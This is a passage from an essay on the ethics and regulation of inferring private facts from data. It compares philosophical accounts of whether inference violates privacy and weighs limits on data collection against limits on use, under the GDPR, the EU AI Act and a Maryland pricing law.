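Rumbold and Wilson softened this conclusion in several ways. The duty lapses when someone can't help drawing the inference, as when a man claims to have spent the summer training as a chef and anyone who tastes his cooking knows at once that he did not. Infringing a right can also be justified on balance. Someone might, for example, tell the family about a sister's job loss so that they can support her. And the duty covers only facts that there is reason to think the person wants to keep private. Rumbold and Wilson would therefore allow researchers to scan tweets for signs of flu, but not for suicidal thoughts.

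Mainz answered that people can sometimes waive a right without meaning to. On some theories, consent is an act of communication, so a person who communicates consent by mistake has still consented. He added that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online, and should be careful. But people can know this without knowing which inferences companies draw, and participants in the experiment by Wang and colleagues had only a modest ability to tell. It is also hard to see how buying unscented lotion communicates consent to a pregnancy estimate.

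Mainz then argued that the view leads to absurd duties. Suppose Tim knows about trucks and voting before Jones moves in, and knows he couldn't stop himself from drawing the conclusion. He would have to look away when Jones drove home, or cover his ears when Jones talked about the truck. If he reasoned badly, he might even have a duty not to take a logic course. Rumbold and Wilson had partly anticipated this by suggesting that a duty may also lapse when keeping it would take unreasonable trouble. Mainz replied that this fits badly with a right strong enough to govern people's thoughts. But Rumbold and Wilson had said they take rights to be less strict than many philosophers do, so the example at most leaves Tim with a weak duty that he will usually be excused from. Companies can also avoid a conclusion much more easily, by not running the model.

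### X-rays and statistics

A third position compares someone who uses an X-ray device to see inside another person's safe with someone who works out the same contents by statistics from facts anyone can observe. Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, defended what he calls the symmetry thesis, that there is no principled reason to treat the two cases differently when the evidence is about equally strong.

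The obvious objection is that statistics cannot give knowledge of an individual. A statistical inference has the form "most Fs are Gs; this person is an F; so this person is probably a G", and the person may be an exception. Statistics may justify only a high credence, or degree of confidence, rather than a belief. Munch replied by asking whether the reasons that privacy violations are bad depend on knowledge. If people need privacy because others may misuse what they learn, a high probability is enough, since an insurer that is 99 percent sure of an illness can refuse a policy as easily as one that has seen the medical file. He calls this interest in privacy "credal privacy".

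The strength condition excludes many actual predictions. In the earlier worked example, the result resembled an X-ray only when several independent clues were combined. Facebook Likes predict any one user's drug use too weakly for the comparison to hold.

Mainz did not try to refute Munch in full, but he offered a different explanation of why people object to the X-ray and often don't object to the statistics. In his view, the person with the X-ray device obtains the evidence illegitimately, while the statistician starts from information properly held. They disagree about whether the wrong lies in getting past the safe or in what the onlooker stands to learn. Both seem to matter. X-raying a safe would be objectionable even if it were empty, which suggests that getting past it is itself a wrong. But if that were the only wrong, it would make no difference whether the safe held a medical report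 or a spare key. An inference could be wrong because of what it reveals without getting past any safe, which would make it less serious than the X-ray but still wrong.

Marmor would probably resist this, because he thought that most worries about misuse are not directly about privacy. People reasonably fear that an employer who learns of a cancer diagnosis will not promote them, but he regarded that interest as separate from privacy. Munch answered that the risk of misuse can make it wrong to find something out, or even to try, before any misuse happens. He compared this with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's point about a man who buys rat poison to kill his wife. The purchase harms nobody, but it is wrong as a step in his plan.

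If an inference wrongs someone by creating a risk that it will be misused or leaked, it can be wrong before anyone uses it. On this view, a shop that draws a conclusion about a customer and then deletes it wrongs her only to the extent that someone might have misused or leaked it in the meantime. If there was no such risk, any objection to the inference must rest on something else, such as her interest in deciding how she appears to others.

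### Whether beliefs can wrong people

The philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder defended a more direct answer in a 2018 paper on "doxastic wronging", arguing that some beliefs wrong the people they are about, however the believer acts. Most philosophers who write about privacy reject this. On the usual view, a racist employer violates someone's rights only by acting on his racist thoughts, for example by refusing to hire her. But people do mind what others think of them, which supports Basu and Schroeder. Someone who learns that a friend has long suspected her of theft will feel wronged even if the friend always treated her well.

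Schneider (2024), in *Analogous Wrongs*, proposed that such a belief can also violate privacy. She compared invasions of privacy with direct discrimination, which is treating people worse on an illicit ground such as race or gender. On her view, privacy violations are states of knowledge or belief that are wrongful because they rest on illicit reasons. The grounds of an inference therefore matter as well as its subject, so two companies could reach the same conclusion about a person and only one of them would wrong that person.

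A common objection is that people can't choose what to believe. Someone who sees rain through the window cannot decide to think it is dry. Since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, it seems that nobody can have a duty not to believe something. Munch argued that privacy rights may sometimes require people to suspend judgment about others' private affairs, but he accepted that this depends on people having some direct control over their beliefs. He added that readers who find this requirement excessive could take it as a reason to revise the usual accounts of why privacy matters. A weaker duty avoids the difficulty because people can often control which evidence they look at and how long they think about it, as a juror does by not reading newspaper reports of the trial.

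The objection hardly affects companies, because a model produces no conclusion until someone builds and runs it. But the model's role also makes it harder to apply Basu and Schroeder's idea to companies. As Mainz pointed out, Tim's computer makes the inference and Tim only reads the output. Even if thoughts can wrong people, a score in a database is not a thought. The strongest case against companies therefore has to be about what they do.

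### Inquiry without knowledge

Munch has since developed an account of this kind. Munch's *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy* starts from a puzzle about the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose mass collection of phone and internet data Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Nobody at the agency looked at most of the data. On the access account, collecting data that nobody looks at doesn't reduce anyone's privacy, yet many people think the agency violated their rights by collecting it.

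Munch suggested that the right to privacy protects people against certain kinds of inquiry, meaning activity aimed at answering a question. Gathering evidence and drawing inferences are both forms of inquiry. Since people can begin an inquiry without finishing it, or reach a false answer, they can violate the right without learning anything. In one of his examples, a man hides a camera in someone's house and never watches the recording. In another, a woman reads a diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs about its owner. Both seem to violate a right.

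Björn Lundgren had argued that putting someone's privacy at substantial risk is enough to violate their right to it, and Carissa Véliz that it is enough to secure a position from which one can easily invade their privacy and to intend to do so. Munch objected to Lundgren's view that the diary reader may be so bad at reasoning that there is almost no risk. He also objected that, on Véliz's view, a woman who bought an X-ray device to spy on someone but never used it would already have violated that person's right. On his own account, she has only acquired the means to inquire. By the same reasoning, a company that holds years of purchase records but never analyses them has not violated anyone's right merely by being able to infer things from them, though it may do so once it runs the analysis. Munch claims only that inquiry is necessary for a violation, so a further argument must show which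 inquiries are wrong.

### Four hard cases

The three positions lead to different answers when the details of an inference change. The last column of the table combines Munch's symmetry thesis with his later account of inquiry.

| Case | Mainz | Rumbold and Wilson | Munch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend guesses a secret | No violation | An infringement if the friend knows it is a secret and sets out to guess it, though often a justified one | Possible |
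| A company makes the same guess about millions | No violation if it obtained the data properly | An infringement for everyone likely to want the fact kept private | Possible, if the evidence is strong |
| The inference is false | No violation of privacy | Unclear, since their examples concern true facts | Possible |
| Nobody reads the result | No violation | Unclear | Possible |

Mainz thinks that the first two cases do not differ in principle. He discusses Facebook using posts by a person's friends to infer the politics of that person, who never joined, and notes that people make such guesses about one another all the time. The number of guesses alone probably doesn't make the difference, because innocent guesses remain innocent however many there are. But a friend often can't help noticing, an excuse that a company lacks because it decides to look.

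The friend also has a different relationship to the person. The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that a fact about one person is another's business if their relationship entitles the other to know it. A doctor may keep track of a patient's health but not their debts, while the reverse is true of a bank and its borrowers. Friends expect each other to notice when something is wrong, but customers do not expect this of a shop. The same distinction would apply to a stranger who pays for an AI agent to compile a dossier on one person, so even a small inquiry can be objectionable.

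In the third case, the access account gives an awkward result. Most of the people flagged as ill by a single clue in the earlier example were healthy. If only a true belief can take away privacy, the shop's conclusion affected the privacy of only the ill customers. Mainz considers it strange that a false belief could violate privacy, and Pan also held that an inference must be accurate to threaten it. Yet the shop treated everyone it flagged the same way, and it would be odd if it had violated the rights of only some of them because of a difference it could not detect. Munch's account avoids this result because the shop was inquiring into the health of all of them. A healthy customer may also have a complaint that has little to do with privacy, since people have an interest in others not holding false beliefs about them.

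Most of the scores that companies compute fit the fourth case. Nobody at Target, for example, needed to look at the scores of shoppers who were unlikely to be pregnant. A company can inquire as well as a person can, so on Munch's view the unread scores could have violated a right. But the comparison with the hidden camera is imperfect, because the man with the camera had no right to be in the house, whereas Target already held its sales records. Even if both were inquiring, whether the scoring was wrong depends on whether Target was entitled to try to find out which shoppers were pregnant.

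### Who should bear the cost of a surprising pattern

If inferring something about Ben from his sister's data can wrong him, she might seem to wrong him too by sharing the data. Munch and Mainz, who disagree about inference, addressed this question together in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*. They described a man who posts online that a genetic test has shown he is predisposed to heart disease. His identical twin, who had taken a similar test and told nobody, is furious because everyone can now infer that he has the same predisposition.

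They treated the twins as a possible exception and argued that sharing facts about oneself does not generally violate other people's rights. They relied on the philosopher Renée Bolinger's condition that a right can impose duties on people only if they can in principle know the facts on which those duties depend. Otherwise, people who try in good faith to respect the right will make mistakes and bear an unfair share of the burden. Someone who posts a picture of a car cannot know which prediction about other drivers the picture will help to train. Munch and Mainz (2023), in *The privacy dependency thesis and self-defense*, added that if such sharing were wrong, others would sometimes be justified in harming the sharer to prevent it, which counts against some versions of the idea.

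They left open whether drawing the inference is wrong, but fairness in distributing burdens counts against the Inference Principle. Jones could not have known that describing his truck would reveal how he votes, and under the principle he bears the whole burden of his ignorance. Tim found the pattern, so he was in a much better position to know what he was about to learn. A defender of the principle could reply that Tim might not know whether Jones minds. Rumbold and Wilson answered that the duty applies only where there is reason to think that someone would mind, and most people know that health and sexuality are often sensitive.

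The more others can infer, the more privacy people like Jones lose under the principle. If AI could infer "everything from everything", as some scholars fear, anyone who disclosed anything would lose the right to privacy over everything. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) argues against this bleak conclusion. The evidence so far supports the paper to some extent, since predictions of income and of later events in people's lives remain rough. But the principle itself sets no limit on how much privacy people could lose as the tools improve.

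### A test with three conditions

Pan, writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, proposed a way to decide which analyses are harmful even if nobody uses the results. A data-mining algorithm violates people's interests in privacy and autonomy if it meets three conditions:

1. It relies on an unexpected correlation.
2. It infers personal information of a particularly sensitive kind.
3. Generating the inference breaches contextual integrity, the norms of the setting the data came from.

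Since scholars disagree about which subjects are sensitive, Pan described sensitivity as a spectrum. A judgment about what someone is like usually reveals much more than a single measurement, and facts about a person's attributes are usually more sensitive than facts about their behaviour. A company learns almost nothing from one meter reading of 3.2 kilowatts at 6:15 in the evening, but it may be able to infer the resident's daily routine and income from a long record of energy use. Pan acknowledged exceptions, such as a bank balance, which is sensitive even though it is a single number.

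One harm on Pan's list is that judging people restricts their freedom, as in Jeremy Bentham's panopticon. In this prison design, a guard could see into every cell but the prisoners could not see him, so they would behave as if he were always watching. Judgment restricts people in this way only if they know or suspect that someone is assessing them. A shop that secretly infers a customer's illness has not changed her behaviour, so the harm to her must be that the shop learned something she had not meant to reveal.

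The first condition answers the complaint about fairness, because it protects people against patterns they could not foresee. Whether Tom's inference meets it depends on whose expectations count, since any doctor knows what dialysis implies but Smith did not. If the purpose is to protect people from revealing things unknowingly, the data subject's expectations should count, and the inference meets the condition. The inference also concerns a sensitive matter, so whether Tom did wrong depends only on the third condition. The norms of a conversation with a doctor probably allow Tom to think about what he has heard.

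That condition is the hardest to apply. Pan noted that contextual integrity gives no ready answer when information stays in one setting and only the conclusion is new, as when a doctor's office infers a patient's race from a list of medicines. Norms about analysis may not exist yet, because until recently few people knew it was possible. Sometimes the data holder's behaviour is evidence of what people would accept. Target's decision to disguise its baby offers, for example, suggests that it expected customers to object.

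## Controlling how data are used over time

The big-data argument concludes that privacy rules should control how data are used, for as long as the holder keeps them. Limits on use are older than big data. The 1973 US report that established notice and consent also included the principle that people should be able to stop an organisation that obtained information for one purpose from using it for another. The big-data argument added the claim that such limits could provide most of the protection for privacy, so that it would matter less who receives data or whether anyone collects them at all.

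### One record over six years

Suppose a supermarket records a customer's purchases in year 0 under her loyalty card number. In year 3 its analyst discovers that people who buy a certain product often have a certain illness, and the supermarket gives every cardholder a score for that illness. In year 5 it sells the scores to an insurer. In year 6 the customer asks the supermarket to delete everything it has about her.

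| Year | What happens | Control of distribution | Control of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The shop records her purchases | Can keep the purchases from the shop, or from everyone but the shop | Can settle which purposes the purchases may serve |
| 3 | The shop finds the pattern and scores her | Does nothing, because no data change hands | Can forbid the shop to score her |
| 5 | The shop sells her score | Can stop the sale | Can stop the insurer from acting on the score |
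| 6 | She asks for deletion | Cannot bring back the insurer's copy | Can still stop the insurer from acting on its copy, and the shop from scoring her again |

Control of distribution is strongest in year 0, because a shop that never had records of her purchases could not have scored her. But at that point she and the shop also know the least about what the purchases will reveal. Control of use can work at any date, provided that somebody finds out what the shop and the insurer are doing.

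Deleting her data in year 6 achieves less than she might expect, because the shop can erase her purchases and keep the pattern. Suppose the shop learned the pattern from 700 ill volunteers, as in the earlier example, and 560 of them, or 80 percent, had bought the product. Even if she had been one of the 560, repeating the calculation without her would give 559 out of 699, or 79.97 percent. If 600 of the 700 withdrew at random, the remaining 100 would still put the figure at about 80 percent, give or take eight points. A pattern that changed much when one person left would have been a poor guide to anyone else. If she uses a loyalty card there again, the shop can score her from her new purchases.

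Some models also memorise particular records, and retraining such a model without a record removes what it memorised of that record. But the pattern a model learns is a fact about a group, and no member can withdraw it. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) concludes more generally that individual rights cannot deal with effects on whole populations, and that the public should govern such data collectively.

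### The case for governing use

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who studies internet governance at Oxford, and the journalist Kenneth Cukier made an early and influential case for the shift in their 2013 book *Big Data*. They argued that most of the value of data lies in later uses that nobody has in mind when collecting them. Under their proposal, an organisation could reuse data without going back to each person for consent, provided it assessed the risks of each new use, took precautions, and answered for any harm. Regulators would set dates by which holders must delete different kinds of data, depending on the risk.

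Mayer-Schönberger later defended the approach by comparing it to other kinds of safety. Shoppers do not run chemical tests on food in the supermarket, and nobody tries the emergency brake before stepping into a lift. People rely on the owner to be responsible and on someone to check. In *Paradigm shift*, he also pointed out that the earliest data protection laws, such as Sweden's of 1973, put the responsibility on those who processed data. Legislators turned to individual rights only when there were too many computers for officials to keep up with the permits. Consent was therefore partly a makeshift. The alternative could fail for the same reason as the permits, since there are far more uses to check now.

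The American version came from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and executives who advise the White House. Its report *Big Data and Privacy* (2014) recommended that policy focus more on how data are used and less on their collection and analysis, largely for technical reasons. A camera or microphone always picks up more than its immediate purpose needs, and two harmless data sets can be revealing when combined, so a rule on collection cannot target the dangerous data. PCAST also did not trust deletion, because data sit in many copies and a holder cannot list everything it has about a person when some of it can only be inferred from other records. It advised policymakers to assume that data, once created, are permanent.

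PCAST defined an actual use as an event that can harm a person or a group, usually one in which a program does something with the data or with the results of analysing them. It did not count analysis alone as a use, because analysis "does not directly touch the individual". On this definition, the supermarket does nothing in year 3 that should concern a regulator, and control begins with the sale in year 5. The big-data scholars' version of use control was wider because it included limits on what a holder may infer. Anyone who thinks that a secret inference can wrong a person, or that a stored score is a danger to her, will find PCAST's version too narrow.

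The legal scholars Jonathan King and Neil Richards reached a similar conclusion in 2014 without relying on the difficulty of controlling collection. They argued that privacy now depended less on secrecy than on the rules that govern personal information. They also had doubts about the phrase "big data", because it drew attention to the size of a data set rather than to the decisions people based on it.

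Solove applied this argument to privacy law in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024). Many privacy laws give extra protection to listed kinds of sensitive data, such as health or religion. Since ordinary data can reveal nearly all of these, he argued, the extra protection either covers almost everything or misses most of what it was meant to protect. He proposed that the law instead base protection on how much harm or risk comes from what a holder does with data. In the supermarket's case, a vitamin purchase would need no special status in year 0, and the law would respond to the risk that the insurer's plan created in year 5.

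The strongest argument for governing use is that the same fact can serve very different ends. A hospital might use the supermarket's score to invite people for a free test, and the insurer might use it to refuse them a policy. A ban on collecting purchase data stops both, whereas a rule about use can allow the invitation and forbid the refusal, even in year 5, when everyone knows what the score is.

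### Nissenbaum's case for limits on collection

Helen Nissenbaum, who with Barocas had criticised reliance on consent, rejected the idea that society should therefore give up limits on collection. Nissenbaum (2017), in *Deregulating Collection*, called this idea "big data exceptionalism" and objected that it fits the business model of the dominant companies suspiciously well. Her suspicion has some support, because the working group that wrote the PCAST report included Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, and Craig Mundie, a senior adviser at Microsoft who had called for controls on use instead of collection. PCAST's claims about sensors and copies could still be correct, since they depend on technical facts.

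Nissenbaum gave a more direct answer in a 2016 lecture, reported in The Brown Daily Herald's *NYU professor questions big data collection* (2016). In 2010 it emerged that Google's Street View vans had been picking up unencrypted Wi-Fi signals while photographing streets. Most people would say that the residents had a complaint as soon as the vans collected the signals, but if only use matters, they had none until Google did something with them. Nissenbaum replied to the claim that nobody can control collection by saying that drug trafficking and financial fraud are also difficult to stop, and governments do not give up on those.

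Her deeper objection was about power. Schneier (2016), in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, linked it to the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who understands freedom as the absence of domination. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. Likewise, a company or government that holds detailed records about people has power over them even if it never opens the files. In the supermarket case, the customer would have a complaint from year 0, three years before anyone learned anything about her health.

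An anonymous reader of Schneier's blog replied that a government also has the physical means to lock up any citizen. Citizens are free because the law forbids the government to do so at will, and a law on the use of data could protect them in the same way. The reply is good because Nissenbaum described the danger as power to act "in an arbitrary way", and power limited by enforced rules is not arbitrary. But the protection then depends entirely on enforcement, and although citizens usually notice when the state locks someone up, a customer does not notice when a shop computes a score.

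### The contextual-integrity test

In Nissenbaum's own theory, contextual integrity, whether an information flow is acceptable depends on whether it fits its setting, so some data collection can be wrong without all of it being wrong. According to Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, a complete description of a flow must specify five things: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information passes. When a patient describes symptoms to a doctor, the patient is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, and the principle is confidentiality. If the doctor sells the same information to an advertiser, the recipient and the principle change, and the new flow breaks a norm.

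Breaking a norm creates a presumption against the new flow, but the presumption can be overcome, since some old norms are bad and some new flows are useful. The next step is to compare the old and new flows by who gains and who loses, how they affect wider values such as fairness and political freedom, and whether they serve the purposes of the setting. The last comparison distinguishes the theory from an ordinary weighing of interests. For example, patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which damages health care itself. By the same reasoning, a doctor may sometimes have to report a contagious disease against the patient's wishes.

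The sale in year 5 clearly fails the test. The type of information is now health, the recipient is an insurer, and the principle is a commercial sale the customer doesn't know about. The insurer gains, people with the illness lose, and customers who learned of the sale would have a reason to stop using their cards.

Year 3 is harder, because the shop is both sender and recipient and only the type of information changes. Nissenbaum rejected companies' usual reasoning that if they may hold the purchases, they may hold whatever follows from them. A customer expects a shop to know about her toiletries and vitamins, but not that she is pregnant, and the statistical link between the two does not entitle the shop to know. If the norm is that Facebook learns a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, Facebook breaks the norm by inferring it.

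Nissenbaum went further and suggested that what can be inferred from data may justify tighter limits on the data themselves. She compared the data to fertiliser. Anyone in the United States could buy ammonium nitrate freely until terrorists used it in bombs. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security proposed not a ban but a requirement that buyers of more than a set amount register. Similarly, a rule could let shops keep records of vitamin purchases for stock control but not under a customer's name.

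The comparison works best when an inference depends mostly on a few pieces of data. A bomb needs a large amount of a particular chemical, but an analyst can replace one strong clue with ten weak ones, and one who loses access to data on vitamins may find other clues. This is why Solove turns to controlling use, and here his position conflicts with Nissenbaum's. Nissenbaum's answer seems better for data that reveal a great deal on their own, such as location or genetic code, and Solove's for the thousands of ordinary facts that reveal something only in combination.

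Nissenbaum also admitted two gaps in the theory. First, people have norms about orders, diagnoses and addresses, but none about a single mouse click or a raw satellite coordinate, which mean nothing until somebody interprets them. A company can therefore collect such data before any norm applies. Second, if the insurer bought the supermarket, it would have the scores without any sale of data. The computer scientist Anupam Datta had urged her to add use to the theory as a sixth element, and takeovers made her think he might be right.

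### What rules about use leave exposed

Outsiders can often detect data collection. A customer can see the camera and the card reader, and a technician can watch what an app sends. But use happens inside the company, and PCAST itself noted that analysis may not be visible from outside. So a regulator, despite having more legal power than a customer, may know no more about what the company is doing. A ban on collection avoids this problem because an institution cannot use data it does not have. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle made this point in a column summarised by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He warned that the choice between regulating collection and regulating use would help determine how much power companies and governments have.

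O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices* gives two examples of US laws that restrict use fairly clearly. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows the use of credit reports only for listed decisions, such as those about loans, jobs and housing, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act forbids health insurers and employers to use genetic data. Both cover a recognisable document or test and a decision that the person learns about. A score that a company mixes into a hundred others is harder to find. Protection also depends heavily on how a law is drafted. The genetic law, for example, does not cover life insurers.

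Rules about how data may be used do not stop thieves, and they may not bind the state. Brookman and Hans (2013) argued in *Why Collection Matters* that people have a legitimate interest in whether anyone collects their data at all, whatever the holder intends. Leaks and government access are among the obvious reasons. These risks grow the longer data are kept. If a record has a 2 percent chance of leaking each year, the chance that it leaks is about 11 percent over six years and about 33 percent over twenty. A later government may also repeal the rules and keep the data.

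PCAST is too pessimistic about deletion here. Nobody can guarantee that every copy is gone, and PCAST mentioned thieves who took debit-card PINs from Target even though its systems held each one only briefly. But deletion is still worthwhile, because a shop that erases its old records leaves a thief much less to take, even if a few copies survive.

Someone also has to decide which uses are wrong. PCAST hoped that a market would make some of these decisions. Organisations that people trust would publish privacy profiles, and a user might choose one from a civil liberties group or a consumer magazine. The organisation would then check apps against the profile, doing the reading that users skip. This would help with apps, which people choose, but not with the insurer in year 5, which the customer did not choose and may not know about. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier propose that the data holder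 assess its own uses first, with penalties for getting it wrong. According to O'Reilly, Hoofnagle feared that companies free to define harm for themselves would collect everything.

These objections are stronger for some uses than for others. People can challenge a use that ends in a visible decision about them, such as a refusal or a price. Limits on collection remain the more reliable protection against uses that stay inside the company or that do slight harm to many people.

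### Purpose limitation and trained models

Under the principle of purpose limitation in the EU's GDPR, an organisation must state specific, explicit and legitimate purposes when it collects personal data, and may not later process the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, the organisation considers how closely it is linked to the original one, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and the safeguards.

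Selling health scores to an insurer has little to do with running the supermarket's loyalty scheme, so the rule should stop the sale, but it is weak in practice. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, point out that the organisation that wants to reuse the data decides for itself whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, and can skip that judgment by obtaining consent to the new purpose. The GDPR also presumes that research and statistics are compatible with any earlier purpose. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, add that shops rarely collect transaction histories or loyalty data to train models, but often want to reuse them for prediction later.

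Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, were most concerned about a gap in legal protection when personal data are used to train a model. They imagined a university hospital that asks psychiatric patients to donate voice recordings so that researchers can train a model to recognise depression. The patients agree because better diagnosis may help others. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on callers to its telephone hotline. The recordings are personal data, and so is the prediction about a caller, but the model itself is a set of numbers that may not identify anyone. If it identifies nobody, the GDPR does not apply to it and so does not limit its use to the purpose the patients agreed to. The caller's rights begin only when the insurer runs the model, and someone who needs insurance may have little choice but to agree.

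Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier proposed two rules to close the gap. Anyone with a model could train, use or pass it on only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. Anyone who wanted to train a new model on existing data, even anonymous data, would first have to show what those data were collected for and keep to that purpose. The insurer could then neither buy the hospital's model nor build its own from the hospital's anonymised files. The danger is realistic. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite reports that UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data, shared anonymised data with insurance companies, and heise online's *AI models* mentions a company that offers employers software to recognise depressed job applicants by their voices.

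To make the rules enforceable, anyone who trains a model would have to consider how others might use it, including in ways the trainer does not intend. If any of those uses were high-risk, the trainer would have to enter the model in a public register. The supervisory authority could also refuse permission to publish the model and require "hosted access" instead, where outsiders send questions to the model on its owner's computers and never get a copy. The owner can then see who uses the model and for what, which partly solves the problem of observation.

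This is the best answer so far to the problem of patterns that survive deletion, because it applies the limit to the pattern itself. It would bind the supermarket in year 6 as firmly as in year 3, whether or not the customer's record still existed. It would also protect people who never gave the shop any data, whereas the ordinary principle protects only people in the files.

If rules limited data and models to stated purposes, a purpose such as "improving our services" would permit almost anything, so regulators would have to insist on narrow ones. Once a model is published, copies are on thousands of computers, and later use that breaks the rules is hard to trace. The rules also suit models built for one task from one source, whereas people wrote the text used to train a general language model for countless purposes. Limiting such a model to those purposes would either forbid it or have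 no effect, so a useful limit would have to apply to each application.

### Expiry, audits, ordered deletion and continuing control

An expiry date limits the use of data in advance, without requiring anyone to foresee what the data will reveal. Under the GDPR, organisations may keep personal data in identifiable form no longer than their purposes require, with exceptions for archives, research and statistics. If the supermarket had been required to erase purchase records after two years, it could not have used purchases from year 0 to score anyone in year 3. It could still have scored current customers on their recent purchases, so expiry mainly protects people who have left or changed. Erasing purchase records would not erase the scores or patterns already derived from them, so those need their own expiry dates. A health score probably deserves a short one, because it stays the same after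 an illness passes.

An auditor checks what a data holder is doing now and can repeat the check as methods change. PCAST described technology that would help, in which each piece of data carries a machine-readable policy. When a program combines data, it works out the policy for the result from the policies of the inputs, the program and the intended use. If purchases carried the instruction "not for health or insurance", the score computed from them would carry it too, and the insurer's software would not load it. This works only as long as everyone's software follows the policies, and PCAST acknowledged that writing policies rich enough for real situations would be a challenge.

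Auditors can sometimes detect how a company uses personal data without access to its files. Researchers have created artificial users who differ in one respect, such as stated gender, and compared the advertisements each received. Nissenbaum cites such an experiment as evidence that targeted advertising discriminates. An auditor could test an insurer the same way, by submitting applications from invented people with different shopping histories. The method detects only uses that change how the company treats people, so it will miss a score that nobody has acted on yet.

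Regulators can also order a company to destroy what it has learned. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. According to the agency, the company had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them, and had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The settlement required it to delete those photos and the models and algorithms built with them. Such an order takes away the profit from a past wrong, which a request to delete one record cannot do. But it requires a proven or admitted violation, it cannot recall knowledge the company has already sold, and a company with lawful data could learn the same pattern again. It is a good deterrent against improper collection but does little to prevent misuse of properly collected data.

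The legal scholar Michael Birnhack (2026) treats control as continuing through the whole relationship. In his account, privacy does not end when a person agrees to collection, because the person should still be able to see and correct the information and to withdraw consent. The customer's control would then begin with her agreement in year 0. This suits data use over time better than a single signature does, and it lets her object in year 3 or year 5 if she knows what has happened, which is a demanding condition. The approach also shares two weaknesses of consent, since the work falls on each person and her control covers only her own record.

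### Two rules that forbid a use

Most of these instruments require somebody to judge each case, but a legislature can also forbid a particular use outright. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act does this for two kinds of inference, and the bans have applied since February 2, 2025. They have no exception for consent and apply regardless of when the data were collected. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

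One ban covers systems that sort individual people by their biometric data, such as their faces or voices, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It does not cover inferences about health, age or sex. It also exempts the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement and the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data sets, for instance to check that a collection of photographs includes enough people of each skin colour. Because the ban applies only to biometric data, it does not stop a company from inferring a man's politics from his Facebook Likes, which is probably more accurate than inferring them from his face.

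The other ban covers systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban applies only to inference from biometric data, so it does not cover software that infers an employee's mood from the wording of e-mails. The Act's preamble also excludes physical states such as pain or tiredness, so the ban does not cover a system that warns a driver who is falling asleep.

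The hospital's voice model shows how narrow the bans are. Neither applies when the insurer uses the model to infer depression from a telephone call, because health is not on the biometric list and the call is not in a workplace or school. The Act classes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, but the insurer may still use the system if it meets duties such as documentation and human oversight. An employer who ran the same model on staff would be closer to breaking a ban, and the case might depend on whether a depressed voice counts as an emotion or a symptom. Neither ban would cover the supermarket's score, wherever it was used, because it is based on purchases.

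The bans forbid companies to sell such systems as well as to use them, and the ban on sales helps with the problem of observation. A regulator that cannot see what happens inside a thousand offices may still see a product on the market and read in its brochure what it infers.

Maryland's 2026 law on grocery prices bars food retailers and delivery services from using a shopper's personal data to charge that shopper a higher price. A supermarket could still infer that a customer is ill, in a hurry, or unlikely to compare prices, but it could not charge her more for bread for that reason. A price is easier to check than a score, since two shoppers who buy the same loaf at the same moment can compare receipts.

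The difficulty is the law's exceptions for loyalty schemes and promotions, without which it would have ended ordinary discount cards. Suppose a shop wants to charge $6 for a product to customers who will pay it and $5 to everyone else. The law forbids it to raise the price for the first group. But if the shop sets the shelf price at $6 and sends a $1 coupon to everyone else, each customer pays what the shop intended. Whether the law prevents this depends on how strictly officials and courts distinguish discounts from disguised price increases, which would require them to find out why the shop left some customers out.

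## Who decides whether an inferred fact is disclosed

People can usually decide who hears a secret about them because they know it before anyone else does. A woman who has taken a pregnancy test can tell her partner tonight, her parents next month and her employer when she has to. With inference, a shop may conclude that a customer is ill before she has seen a doctor. Because she doesn't know, she can't ask the shop to keep the conclusion private, correct it or prepare her family for it. Even when the person knows first, as the daughter in the Target story did, the company can take away her choice of when to tell others.

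A data holder can disclose an inferred fact to third parties such as insurers and advertisers, to people close to the data subject such as her parents, or to the data subject herself. Even though the fact is about her, telling her can do harm, because she may not have wanted to know it and can't unlearn it.

### Telling the person herself

The argument for a person's right to know an inferred fact is that it concerns her life and she may be able to act on it. Until she is told, only the data holder can do so. The argument is strongest for an illness that doctors can treat if they find it early, because she loses the chance of treatment if nobody tells her.

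The right not to know comes from medical genetics, where a test can reveal an illness decades before it begins. Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age, and doctors had no cure for it when testing began. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A blood test can show in advance whether they have, yet most people at risk have chosen not to take it. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine entitles people to know any information collected about their health and requires others to respect a wish not to be told.

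The philosopher John Harris and the legal scholar Kirsty Keywood objected in 2001 that people do not exercise autonomy by refusing facts they need for their own decisions. Someone who may develop Huntington's might decide differently about having children after seeing a test result. The bioethicist Roberto Andorno argued in 2004 that choosing not to know can itself be an autonomous choice. But he thought people had to make that choice explicitly, and that nobody should presume it for them.

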